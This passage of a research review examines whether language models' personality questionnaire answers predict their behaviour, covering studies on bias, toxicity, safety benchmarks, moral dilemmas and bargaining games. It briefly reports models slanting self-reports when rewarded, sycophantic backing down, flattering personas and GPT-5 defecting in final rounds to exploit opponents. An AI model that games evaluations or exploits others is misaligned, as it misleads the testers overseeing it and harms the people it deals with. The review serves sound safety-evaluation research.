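The result for social bias is stable, but models expressed stronger intentions to avoid bias in the same conditions in which they made more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreement with theory, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But the human correlations they cite are much weaker, at roughly .15 to .25 in size. The theory is also easier to confirm when a positive correlation counts as a success in one task and a negative one counts as a success in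 another. Anyone using the questionnaire as a warning would trust the model most in the conditions where it was most biased, unless they already knew that the sign was reversed.

Averages also obscure large differences between models. Once the task moved to a separate conversation, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall (.65 and .66). Qwen3 235B, the one model that had beaten chance in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a correlation of −.53 even when it could see its questionnaire answers. Personas made self-reports more stable across conversations in most cases, but did not restore the correlation with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

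Kocielnik and colleagues are right that the Big Five was a poor choice and that a more specific question can predict behaviour better. But it does better because it nearly asks about the behaviour itself, so a stated intention is weaker evidence of a trait than the modesty items that predict cheating in people. It may still be useful if a tester knows which act to worry about and the model has no reason to slant its answers. Testers can't safely assume either condition for deception, and the faking study suggests that models do slant their answers when a situation rewards it. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend that safety testers collect self-reports and behaviour in separate sessions. This seems right, but in their own data, most models' self-reports don't predict their behaviour under that condition.

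### Comparing one model with another

All of this concerns changes within a single model. A company choosing between two models, or a regulator screening many, needs to compare models, and in that comparison each model contributes only one data point.

A correlation measured across only a few models has a wide confidence interval. To calculate a 95% interval, the correlation r is converted to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a roughly normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. An observed correlation of 0.3 gives z = 0.310. With 11 models the standard error is 0.354, so the interval for z is 0.310 ± 0.693, or −0.383 to 1.003, which converts back to correlations of −0.37 to 0.76. With 25 models the standard error is 0.213 and the correlation interval runs from −0.11 to 0.62.

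A correlation of 0.3 in a study of 11 models is therefore compatible with a strong positive relation, no relation, or a moderate negative one. With 25 models, the same result would rule out a strong negative relation but not a correlation of zero. The observed correlation must reach about 0.60 with 11 models, or 0.40 with 25, for its confidence interval to exclude zero, and an observed correlation of 0.3 would need 44 models. Samples of 11 or 25 models would usually miss links as weak as those between people's traits and their choices in economic games.

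Small samples can rule out a strong relation, which a questionnaire would need in order to replace behavioural testing. The calculation also assumes independent cases, which models seldom are. If 25 models came from 17 developers and each developer counted as a single case, an observed correlation of 0.3 would have an interval from −0.21 to 0.68.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) is the best study comparing unmodified models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour. It tests whether self-reports fail to predict behaviour only because researchers borrow questionnaires written for people. Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or flattering the user, and gave each item to each of 25 models 30 times. The answers fell into five groups. The group most relevant to safety,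 which he calls Guardedness, covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests.

To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 realistic user prompts. 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three language models rated all 2,500. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards, since models gave nearly the same answers each time and the five groups reappeared when he split the data in half. But the average correlation between self-report and human ratings was .09, with an interval from −.07 to .18. For Guardedness it was −.14. People and the judging models agreed quite well (.63) on which models were cautious, and the human ratings were consistent enough to allow a correlation of up to about .78 with the questionnaire. Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire answers placed it slightly below average on Guardedness, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above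 average.

Of the five groups, only Verbosity came close to predicting behaviour, and its interval also included zero. The interval for Guardedness ran from −.49 to .16, which excludes the strong positive relation a screening test would need. Guardedness may still have no relation to behaviour, or one as weak as the link between Machiavellianism and selfish play in people, which the interval only just includes.

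Contreras also included items that described a scenario and offered four possible responses, similar to those Popa and colleagues used. The models' rankings on these items were almost unrelated to their rankings on ordinary agree-or-disagree items about the same topics (average correlation −.07). This difference between formats may also help explain why GPT-4 could look dark on one scale and not on another.

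In his data, self-reports of being responsive and helpful correlated .53 with ratings from language models but only .18 with ratings from people. The comparison rests on one uncorrected test, but it suggests that researchers could confirm a model's self-description with another model's ratings and still be wrong about how the first model treats people.

### Sexism, racism and moral advice

The tests of sexism, racism and morality scales examine the behaviour closest to harm in ordinary use. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three established questionnaires and paired each questionnaire with a realistic task. One model could not follow the task instructions, so the comparison with behaviour covers 16 models. By the same calculation as before, a correlation across 16 models would have to be about .50 to be distinguishable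 from zero.

The sexism task counted stereotyped words such as "warm" or "brilliant" in reference letters that the models wrote for 24 women and 24 men with matching ages and occupations. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to people who differed only in whether they said they were white or Black. The score was the difference in how well off the recommended neighbourhoods were. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured values such as fairness, care or respect for authority.

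Questionnaire scores were consistent with one another. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of .47), as people do. But the correlations between questionnaire scores and task behaviour were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models with lower scores tended to show more bias in their letters and recommendations. Reversing the order of the answer options also changed many answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items.

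The letter task has a flaw that weakens the sexism result. Its published list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "him" and "her" but not "his". Since "her" is the counterpart of both "him" and "his", if a model wrote identical letters and changed only the pronouns, the woman's letter would contain more communal words. This raises every model's bias score. The scores also ranged only from 1.42 to 1.75, where 1 means no difference between the sexes, so small errors could easily reorder the models.

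A more general problem for such comparisons is that models' behaviour may vary little. In dilemmas about authority, each of the 16 models recommended deferring between 23% and 34% of the time, which leaves little variation for any questionnaire to predict. Released models have had similar training towards similar ideals. The link might be stronger in a sample that also included models whose training had gone wrong, such as emergently misaligned models, whose self-descriptions can change along with their conduct.

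The housing scores vary widely, and the pattern could help explain a negative correlation. Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters showed almost no difference between white and Black users (0.01), compared with 1.43 for the 4-billion version and 2.56 for the 12-billion one. Qwen 2.5 rose from 0.86 with 7 billion parameters to 3.21 with 72 billion. Jung and colleagues note that larger models within a family tended to show more racial bias in this task while scoring as less racist on the questionnaire. A very small model may treat users equally only because it hasn't learned which neighbourhoods are rich, whereas a larger one has learned that and also which answers to a racism questionnaire people approve of. If so, both scores partly measure how much a model has learned, and the questionnaire would make the models that have learned the most look safest, whatever they recommended.

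## Trait prompts and scores on tests of moral judgement, toxicity and safety

Prompts can create much larger differences in behaviour than exist between released models. Researchers tell a model to be honest and modest, tell the same model to be greedy and sly, and compare its answers on a standard test. These experiments bear on the persona claim, that the same model behaves worse when given a darker character. The effects are often large, but some prompts nearly describe the behaviour that the test measures.

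### Personas for the six HEXACO factors

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, gave personas to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They wrote two prompts for each HEXACO factor, based on the standard descriptions of high and low scorers. Each prompt begins "You are a person who" and lists four tendencies. The high Honesty-Humility persona avoids manipulating others, feels little temptation to break rules, has no interest in luxury and claims no special status. The low persona flatters others to get what it wants, is inclined to break rules for profit, seeks material gain and feels very important.

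The models then took the 100-item HEXACO questionnaire in character. On the factor the prompt described, the high personas scored between 4.38 and 5.00 out of 5 and the low personas between 1.00 and 1.69, so the models had clearly followed the instruction.

To measure bias, the researchers used 29,246 multiple-choice questions from the BBQ dataset. Each question concerns two people from different social groups, such as an older and a younger person, and gives too little information to choose between them, so the right answer is always "unknown". The bias score is (1 − accuracy) × (2b − 1), where b is the share of wrong answers that fit the stereotype. If a model wrongly picks one of the two people in 10% of questions, and 70% of those picks fit the stereotype, it scores 0.10 × 0.4, or 4%. If it picks someone in 4% of questions, and 70% of those picks still fit the stereotype, it scores 1.6%.

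For the writing tests, the models continued 3,014 sentence openings from BOLD, a dataset about professions, gender, race, religion and politics. They also continued 1,199 openings from the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text that tends to make models write abusive continuations. One program rated how positive or negative the continuations were, and a classifier called Perspective estimated the probability that a reader would find them toxic.

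The table shows averages across the three models. The bias column is the low persona's score minus the high persona's, in percentage points. Toxicity is measured on RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the high persona's score minus the low persona's on the researchers' combined measure of positive and non-toxic writing for both datasets.

| Factor | Bias, low minus high | Toxicity, high persona | Toxicity, low persona | Combined writing score, high minus low |
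|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.31 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 0.82 |
| Honesty-Humility | 0.92 | 12.0 | 13.8 | −0.42 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.82 | 14.6 | 18.1 | 0.13 |
| Emotionality | 0.41 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 0.20 |
| Extraversion | 0.39 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 0.49 |
| Openness | −0.40 | 12.5 | 19.0 | 0.40 |

Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. The low-agreeableness prompt describes someone who holds grudges, criticises others' shortcomings and angers easily, so the persona unsurprisingly wrote abusive text. The bias result is more informative because the prompt doesn't mention any social group, yet the persona scored significantly above the no-persona baseline in all three models. Part of the rise may be only because a stubborn, critical character is less willing to answer "unknown", which raises the bias score even if its preference for stereotypes stays the same.

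Honesty-Humility came second for bias, with an effect less than a third as large, and the low persona did not differ significantly from the baseline in any model. But the average understates the effect because positive and negative scores for different groups cancel out. Under the low Honesty-Humility prompt, Qwen's average was −0.39, which looks almost unbiased. Its score was 9.25 on questions about disability and −12.38 on questions about socio-economic status, where a negative score means the model favoured the answer that contradicts the stereotype. If we ignore the signs and average the sizes of the scores over all 11 categories, the two traits are close, with a gap between the low and high personas of about 2.1 points for Honesty-Humility and 2.6 for Agreeableness.

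Without a persona, the three models' toxicity scores averaged 20.2, and ten of the twelve personas lowered that average. High Honesty-Humility lowered it by about 8 points and low Honesty-Humility by about 6, so most of the improvement apparently came from having a persona at all, or from something the prompts share, such as describing an ordinary person. Wang and colleagues recommend high-trait personas as a low-effort way to reduce toxicity, but they did not test a persona with no particular traits, which would show how much of the benefit comes from the trait. The gap between the high and low personas is smaller for Honesty-Humility than for any other factor, although Honesty-Humility is the HEXACO factor that best predicts cheating in people.

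The dishonest (low Honesty-Humility) persona even does better on the combined writing score. On BOLD, about 30% of the continuations were positive without a persona, 45% with high Honesty-Humility and 91% with low Honesty-Humility. The dishonest persona scores well because it flatters people. When one RealToxicityPrompts opening invited an insult to anyone who criticises the speaker, GPT-4o-mini's low-Agreeableness persona called such a person an "absolute fool", while its low Honesty-Humility persona called them an "absolute genius". Two of the three components of the combined score measure sentiment, so compliments improve it whatever their motive. Members of the research team who rated a sample of the texts, without knowing which persona had produced them, also found the dishonest persona's texts more positive and less toxic than those written without a persona.

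This result was unexpected, but the prompt explains it, since the low Honesty-Humility description begins with flattering others. The researchers checked their findings by having GPT-4.5 reword the prompts, and the results barely changed. The reworded prompt still describes a flatterer, though, so the check only rules out an effect of the exact wording. A better check would be to keep the greed and self-importance in the description, remove the flattery and see whether the compliments disappear.

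Also unexpectedly, the high-Openness persona gave more biased answers than the low-Openness one in GPT-4o-mini and Llama, although Wang and colleagues cite research in which more open people are less prejudiced. The high- and low-Extraversion personas both significantly reduced GPT-4o-mini's bias, which is hard to attribute to the trait. Only the Agreeableness results fit the researchers' conclusion that their findings mirror those on people.

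### Carelessness and the safety benchmarks

These personas had little effect on the models' knowledge. Accuracy on college-level exam questions, averaged over the models, varied by about two points at most. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) tested much stronger prompts on GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models. The researchers described the high and low ends of each Big Five trait with a string of adjectives, put "extremely" in front of every one, and told the models to respond in a way that matched the description. The adjectives for low Conscientiousness included unsure, messy, irresponsible, lazy, negligent and careless.

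The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice tests. ETHICS covers moral judgements, such as whether an action is wrong. TruthfulQA has questions on which many people hold false beliefs. WMDP tests knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and MMLU tests general knowledge. In the sycophancy test, the researchers rejected the model's answer and recorded whether it backed down. The table gives scores in per cent, averaged over several rewordings of the high and low Conscientiousness prompts.

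| Test | High Conscientiousness | Low Conscientiousness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, commonsense morality | 69.2 | 54.9 | −14.3 |
| ETHICS, virtue | 90.9 | 84.7 | −6.3 |
| ETHICS, justice | 74.3 | 69.6 | −4.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.9 | 66.5 | −13.5 |
| WMDP, mean of three parts | 75.3 | 71.8 | −3.5 |
| MMLU | 86.2 | 82.2 | −4.0 |
| Backing down when challenged | 29.3 | 76.1 | +46.8 |

Fitz and colleagues describe lower Conscientiousness as catastrophic for safety, with losses of 20 to 40 points. The average differences are well below that, except for backing down. They also count the lower WMDP score as a loss of safety, but WMDP measures dangerous knowledge, so a model with a lower score is, if anything, safer. On both WMDP and MMLU, a persona described as careless made more mistakes.

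Random guessing probably isn't the main cause of the careless persona's lower ethics scores. Suppose the persona guesses at random on a share q of questions and answers the rest as well as before. If its accuracy was a and a random guess is right with probability g, its accuracy falls by q × (a − g). MMLU has four options, so a fall of 4.0 points from 86.2 means that q is 4.0/61.2, or about 6.5%. Commonsense morality has two options, and guessing on 6.5% of its questions would lower the score by only 0.065 × 19.2, or about 1.3 points. The actual fall was 14.3 points. Fitz and colleagues also give a calculation in which MMLU fell by 14.6 points, from 84.6 to 70.0. That implies guessing on about a quarter of the questions, which would still lower the commonsense morality score by less than 5 points. However, a persona that reads carelessly could do worse on moral scenarios that depend on one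 detail.

We can't tell from the benchmark scores which of two explanations is right. The persona may have made the model's moral judgement worse, or the model may have known the right answers but given the ones an irresponsible, negligent person would give, as the prompt instructed. The sycophancy result is the clearest example of the second. The first adjective in the prompt is "extremely unsure", and an unsure person will usually back down when told an answer is wrong.

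Another of their personas combined low Agreeableness and low Conscientiousness with high Neuroticism, a profile chosen to resemble the dark triad. Accuracy on commonsense morality fell by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 in Llama 3 70B, while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than 3 in both. This nearly rules out incompetence as the explanation for the worse moral answers. Fitz and colleagues take the result as evidence that personality affects safety separately from capability, though they acknowledge that they did not fully combine the personas with controls that hold capability fixed.

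Even with a fixed-capability control, two further conditions would be needed to tell whether a low score reflects poor ethics or skilled role-play. The first is a persona that is just as lazy and disorganised but explicitly kind and honest. If its ETHICS score fell equally far, carelessness would be the cause. If it didn't, the cause would be the words with moral content, such as "irresponsible". The second condition keeps the careless persona in the prompt but has the model step out of character to say which answer is correct. If the model recovered its usual score, it had kept its moral knowledge and was playing a part. Although this distinction is no comfort to someone who receives careless medical advice from a model in character, it matters for prediction, because a low score that comes from following the prompt is little evidence of what the same model would do under another prompt.

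The Short Dark Triad (SD3) scores also do not track the losses. GPT-4.1 was the model most sensitive to the low-Conscientiousness prompt, yet the prompt lowered its Machiavellianism score from 2.6 to 2.2 and raised its psychopathy score only from 1.3 to 1.8. A prompt to be neither high nor low on any trait raised its psychopathy score more, to 2.8, although its TruthfulQA accuracy improved by 3.9 points. A tester who relied on the questionnaire would therefore have been more concerned about this neutral prompt than the low-Conscientiousness one. In Llama 3 70B, by contrast, the low-Conscientiousness prompt raised the psychopathy score from 1.3 to 3.9.

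A persona can also do well on one test and badly on another. Prompts for high Extraversion made writing more cheerful and less toxic in the HEXACO study, but here they lowered TruthfulQA scores by 4.6 to 9.4 points in three models.

### Exaggerated villains in moral dilemmas

To find out whether a persona resembles a person with the same trait, researchers need to compare its answers with those of people who have taken the same test. A benchmark with an answer key can show only that the persona lowers a score. The CNI model is suitable for this comparison because it separates three influences on how someone answers a moral dilemma: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

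In this model, a person answers according to the consequences with probability C. Otherwise, they follow the norm with probability N, and if they do neither, they prefer inaction with probability I. When a norm forbids an action that would do more good than harm, the probability of refusing to act is therefore (1 − C) × [N + (1 − N) × I]. With C at 0.2, I at 0.5 and N at 0.4, that is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. With N at zero it is 40%, and all of those refusals come from reluctance to act. Researchers estimate the three values by varying whether the norm in each dilemma forbids or requires the action, and whether the action's benefits outweigh its harms.

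*Associations of Aversive ('dark') Traits and Affiliative ('light') Traits with Moral-Dilemma Judgments* (2024) applied the CNI model to people, using seven traits. The four dark traits were the dark triad and sadism. The other three form the "light triad" of Kantianism (treating people as ends in themselves), humanism (valuing each person's worth) and faith in humanity (believing that people are basically good). In a 2026 paper in *Ethics & Behavior*, a team led by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli compared people with language models on these traits, using the judgements of 404 people in China and 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek under dark and light trait prompts. The findings below come from *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, an article in the newsletter Beautiful Minds by one of the psychologists who developed the light triad scale.

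In the human sample, people with darker traits were less sensitive to moral norms and people with lighter traits were more sensitive. Among individual traits, Machiavellianism and sadism went with lower sensitivity to norms and Kantianism with higher, while people with more faith in humanity were more inclined to act. The models reproduced the overall direction of the human results, but under dark prompts their sensitivity to norms was close to zero, far more extreme than anything in the human data. They also responded in much the same way to prompts describing Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy or sadism, even though the researchers had supplied background on how the traits differ. Their responses to the different light traits were also similar to one another.

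The exaggeration and the merging may partly be the same finding. If every dark prompt pushes N to its lowest possible value, the dark traits can't differ on N, even if the model has learned how they differ. Milder prompts, describing someone as slightly or fairly Machiavellian, would show whether the traits differ when N is above its minimum. Dark traits also overlap heavily in people, so the merging is more humanlike than it seems.

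Models can separate the traits in other tasks. In Fitz and colleagues' data, the high-Extraversion prompt raised GPT-4.1's narcissism score from 3.1 to the maximum of 5 and lowered its Machiavellianism score from 2.6 to 1.9. The low-Agreeableness prompt raised both to 5, a score hardly anyone would get. The low-scoring HEXACO personas were also bad in quite different ways, one insulting and the other ingratiating. A model seems to produce a distinctive character when the prompt describes distinctive habits or the questionnaire mentions them. A dilemma about sacrificing one person for several others provides fewer of these cues, which makes it easier for the model to play a generic bad person.

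Two Chinese studies come closest to repeating this comparison. In *Personality-based alignment of large language models and its impact on moral judgment*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used HEXACO prompts with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5. The prompt for high Honesty-Humility described a character who is honest, fair, sincere, modest and not greedy. High Honesty-Humility, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness each made the models less likely to choose the utilitarian option, which accepts harm to some people for a greater overall benefit. The light prompts in Wubuli's study had an effect in the same direction. But philosophers disagree about whether the utilitarian option is wrong, and a fall in utilitarian choices could come from more respect for norms, less concern for consequences or a greater reluctance to act, of which only the first is what "more ethical" would usually mean here.

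Their earlier study, *When AI “possesses” personality* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2025), compared 4,832 responses from GPT-4 and ERNIE 4.0 with data from 370 people, using good and evil personality dimensions from Chinese research. The good dimensions mattered more than the evil ones for the agreement between models and people, and the dimension for conscientiousness and integrity mattered most. This is some evidence that the good traits, at least, are not completely merged.

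If trait prompts produce caricatures, the size of a persona's effect is a poor estimate of how much the trait matters. Most people who score low on Honesty-Humility still don't cheat when they can, so a persona that ignores moral norms altogether differs from them in more than the strength of the trait. A developer who tested only with such personas might overestimate the danger of a mildly selfish model, or fail to recognise one because it would behave so differently from the personas tested.

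In these experiments, the model completed a sentence, picked an option or said what it would do in an imaginary emergency. It had nothing to gain, and its answers affected nobody. This is a particular problem for testing Honesty-Humility, which people show most clearly when they have a chance to exploit someone. A persona that flatters others to get what it wants had nothing to gain from completing a sentence in BOLD, so its dishonesty showed up only as cheerful text. If a sales agent gave the same compliments to a customer who was about to overpay, they would contribute to harm. Bargaining experiments, such as the Ultimatum Game study in *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026), do put another player's payoff at risk.

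## Trait prompts in bargaining, trust and obedience experiments

Psychologists have measured the traits of thousands of people and then had them play bargaining games. If a trait prompt makes a model greedier, researchers can check whether the same trait correlates with greed in people, and how strongly.

### The dark factor in the Ultimatum Game

In the version of the Ultimatum Game that Ferraz and colleagues used, the proposer has €40 and chooses between two offers. An even split gives each player €20, and an 80:20 split gives the proposer €32 and the responder €8. The players get these amounts if the responder accepts the offer, and nothing if the responder rejects it.

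A proposer can make a fair offer for selfish reasons. If responders always accept an even split, the 80:20 offer earns the proposer more on average only when its chance of acceptance is above 62.5% (20/32). A selfish proposer who expects a lower chance should therefore offer the even split too. The responder's choice is even harder to interpret, because the dark factor (D) covers both greed, which is a reason to take the €8, and spite, which is a reason to reject it.

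The human benchmark comes from Hilbig and Thielmann (2025), *Toward a (more) parsimonious account of the link between ‘dark’ personality*. In that study, 4,166 people answered the D questionnaire and then made one decision, as proposer or responder, with the same amounts. About 81% of proposers offered the even split, and 81% of responders accepted the uneven one. Each additional standard deviation of D roughly halved the odds of offering an even split (odds ratio 0.51) and cut the odds of accepting an uneven one by about 60% (odds ratio 0.40).

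Ferraz and colleagues misstate this second result in their introduction. They describe people high in D as more willing to accept the 80:20 split, and they hypothesise that models will behave the same way. Their own analysis of the human data shows that people high in D were less willing to accept it.

The people in this study, like the models, played for imaginary money, so the benchmark may overstate how selfishly people high in D would act with real euros.

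Ferraz and colleagues tested 17 open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. The prompt explained what D is, assigned the model a level from 1 to 5 with a short description, and asked for a decision and a brief justification. Each model made about 2,000 decisions per level in each role, half at a low temperature and half at a high one. The table shows the averages across models.

| Level | Character in the prompt | Even split offered | 80:20 split accepted |
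|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Puts fairness and cooperation before personal gain | 91% | 69% |
| D2 | Sometimes self-interested, but cautious about harming others | 77% | 78% |
| D3 | Balances own interests with those of others | 42% | 92% |
| D4 | Tends to put own gain first and exploits others when necessary | 18% | 86% |
| D5 | Ruthless, willing to harm others, and may enjoy their suffering | 17% | 75% |

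As proposers, the models changed in the same direction as people, but by about a third more. The share of even splits fell by 74 percentage points between D1 and D5 in the models, and by 56 points (from 90% to 34%) between the lowest and highest of five bands of human scores. This fits the exaggeration that trait prompts produced in moral dilemmas.

The odds ratios, 0.22 per standard deviation in models and 0.51 in people, are not comparable and so don't show a wider gap. One standard deviation covers more of the scale in models, where it is about 1.4 levels because they received all five levels equally often, than in people, most of whom score low on D. The equal assignment also means we can't conclude that models are greedier by default because they offered even splits only 49% of the time overall, since two fifths of their decisions came from personas that put their own gain first.

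Individual models also changed more abruptly than the averages did. At the highest levels of D, 12 of the 17 models chose the selfish split more than 99% of the time, so much of the smooth decline comes from averaging models that switch at different levels. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 always offered the even split at D1 and D2 and never at D3, D4 or D5. The D3 prompt describes someone who balances self-interest with the interests of others, yet it had the same effect on these two models as the description of a ruthless person.

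Some models barely responded to the prompt. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters offered an even split in only 2.1% of its decisions, while a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion did so in 93.8%. Gemma's kindest persona, D1, would have been fair only 10.5% of the time even if it had made all of the model's fair offers. DeepSeek's ruthless persona must have been fair at least 69% of the time. The even split was option A in the prompt, so a preference for one letter may explain some of this difference in models this small. Either way, you could not tell from the assigned level of D which of these two models would make the fairer offer.

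The design is also circular. The D1 description puts fairness and cooperation above personal gain, and the model then has to choose between an even split and a personal gain, so we would expect the prompt to have an effect.

### Responders, and a prompt based on the wrong theory

As responders, the models behaved quite differently from people. In people, acceptance fell by 76 percentage points from the lowest band of D to the highest, so at most 24% of the highest band accepted. The models accepted 75% of the time at D5, slightly more often than at D1. The assigned level explained only 4% of the variance in responders' choices, compared with 37% for proposers. Differences between models explained 42% of the variance in responders' choices. Five models accepted every offer at every level, while an uncensored version of Llama 2 accepted only about 20%.

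The word "fairness" appeared in 89% of justifications at D1 and 9% at D5. Responders' language shifted in this way even though their choices changed little. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models complied with the persona in words without a matching change in motivation, and suggest that training keeps the choices stable when the payoffs are explicit.

A simpler explanation is that the choices were in character. Someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests should prefer €8 to nothing, and can explain the choice without mentioning fairness. Someone who cares about fairness could reject the offer on principle or accept it to cooperate. The fall in acceptance from D3 to D5 might even come from the D5 persona's willingness to harm others, since rejecting the offer costs the proposer €32. Most of the models seem to lack the spite of people who score high on D, and the prompt emphasises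 self-interest more than spite.

Ferraz and colleagues also gave five of the models a second set of prompts, which explained what each level of D meant for the game. The new prompts described the low-D responder as feeling compelled to punish greed even at a cost, and the high-D responder as considering it irrational to reject money. The correlation between D and acceptance in these five models averaged −.29 with the original prompts, close to the human figure of −.31, and +.46 with the new ones.

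Ferraz and colleagues present this as a trade-off in which the models became more sensitive to D but less like people. But the new prompts matched the mistaken hypothesis and described the reverse of the human pattern, and the models followed them. Results from a trait prompt therefore reflect the researcher's theory of the trait as much as they reflect the model. Without the human data, the new prompts would have looked like an improvement, because they produced a clear effect in the predicted direction.

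### Agreeable characters and electric shocks

*Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) used Big Five trait prompts that did not mention the Ultimatum Game the models would play. The prompts described each trait with a list of adjectives and set its strength on a nine-point scale by adding words such as "a bit" or "extremely". On a questionnaire, the models described themselves as the prompts intended. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, then played the responder in a game over $10, with 50 runs for each combination of offer and trait level.

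In a 2007 doctoral thesis by Pranjal Mehta, people high in Agreeableness or Openness were more likely to accept unfair offers. More agreeable model personas also accepted more of these offers, but more open personas accepted fewer in every model. Only GPT-4, now obsolete, changed steadily as the trait level rose. In the other models, raising a trait by one level sometimes reversed part of its effect.

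The second test was based on Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer. In the original, the shocks were fake, but the teachers did not know this. At 315 volts the learner pounds on the wall and stops responding. Zakazov and colleagues had a model write the teacher's actions as a story, one stage at a time. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter insisted, and the run ended when the teacher stopped or kept refusing. The table shows the average stage at which the run ended, so a lower number means less obedience.

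| Model | No persona | Least agreeable | Most agreeable | Least conscientious | Most conscientious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 | 28.5 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 | 33.3 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6 | 27.1 | 15.4 | 19.1 | 25.3 |

When Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2015) ran a version of the experiment with people, more agreeable and more conscientious participants gave stronger shocks. But in all three models, the most agreeable teachers stopped earliest. With GPT-4o, all of them withdrew before 315 volts, and they apologised to the learner and expressed remorse.

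Zakazov and colleagues found no significant difference between either extreme of conscientiousness and the runs with no persona. In Llama, one of the three models, the two extremes differed from each other in the same direction as in humans. Comparing them directly gives a p-value of about .03 if all 50 runs in each condition counted, which is weak evidence of an effect.

One explanation for the Agreeableness results is that the trait combines kindness with a tendency to go along with others. Both are reasons to accept a poor offer, so the results for models and people match in the Ultimatum Game. In Milgram's experiment the two conflict, because kindness to the learner means defying the experimenter. People's tendency to comply apparently outweighed their kindness, while the models wrote agreeable characters who were simply good. Zakazov and colleagues similarly suggest that the trait stood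 in for how good or evil the teacher was.

Because the models depart from the human pattern here, a developer can't use findings about agreeable people to predict what an agreeable persona will do. The departure isn't a moral failing in this case, since most readers would prefer the teacher who stops. But a developer relying on the human research would watch for an agreeable customer-service agent obeying harmful orders, and if the agent is only kind, the danger is a different one.

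I would put less weight on these comparisons than on the dark factor results, because each human benchmark comes from a single study. Zakazov and colleagues also dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the obedience test because it kept apologising and declining to pretend, though this refusal was arguably its most relevant behaviour. A trait's effect can also change with an update to the same model. Of two GPT-4o versions released three months apart, the newer was less willing to continue the shocks and much more sensitive to the agreeable persona.

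### Cooperation over repeated rounds

In a repeated game, a player can build trust or retaliate, so a trait has more ways to affect behaviour. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma games. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

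The opponents were five simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. The fourth, Tit-for-Tat, began by cooperating and then copied the model's previous move. The fifth cooperated until the model defected once, then defected for the rest of the game.

Sakai and colleagues first gave each model a Big Five questionnaire 20 times. The Agreeableness scores were almost identical, at 4.24 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 4.27 for the other two models, compared with a human average of 3.66. But GPT-3.5-turbo often cooperated even with the opponent that always defected, which made it easy to exploit. GPT-5 usually cooperated with friendly opponents until the last round and then defected, when they could no longer retaliate. Against Tit-for-Tat, this earns 32 points instead of 30. Such similar Agreeableness scores cannot explain the difference in how the models played.

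The researchers then told each model its own scores and had it play again. This trait prompt is unusual because it describes the model only as its own answers did. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o cooperated more with the random and always-defecting opponents and earned less. GPT-5 cooperated with friendly opponents almost 100% of the time, nearly eliminating its last-round defections, but still played cautiously against the constant defector. If the default profile had already been governing the models' play, the reminder should have changed little. The scores seem to have worked as instructions once they were in the prompt, much as questionnaire answers left in view changed sycophantic behaviour in the study by Kocielnik and colleagues.

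Finally, Sakai and colleagues set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the others at their measured values. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect on cooperation in all three models, and the other four traits had little. Higher agreeableness increased cooperation, which matches research on people in repeated games of this kind. It is unknown whether the effect is the same size in people, because none played these opponents under the same conditions.

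Even with these extreme scores, the models showed no clearly exploitative behaviour, according to the published conclusion quoted in Hedrih (2026), *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*. The researchers suggest that safety training may discourage such behaviour. But the D5 prompt in the Ultimatum Game produced selfish offers 83% of the time, so safety training doesn't generally prevent selfish play. The prompt's wording probably matters more, because "Agreeableness: 1" leaves the model to decide what a disagreeable player would do, whereas the D5 description includes harming and manipulating others for personal gain.

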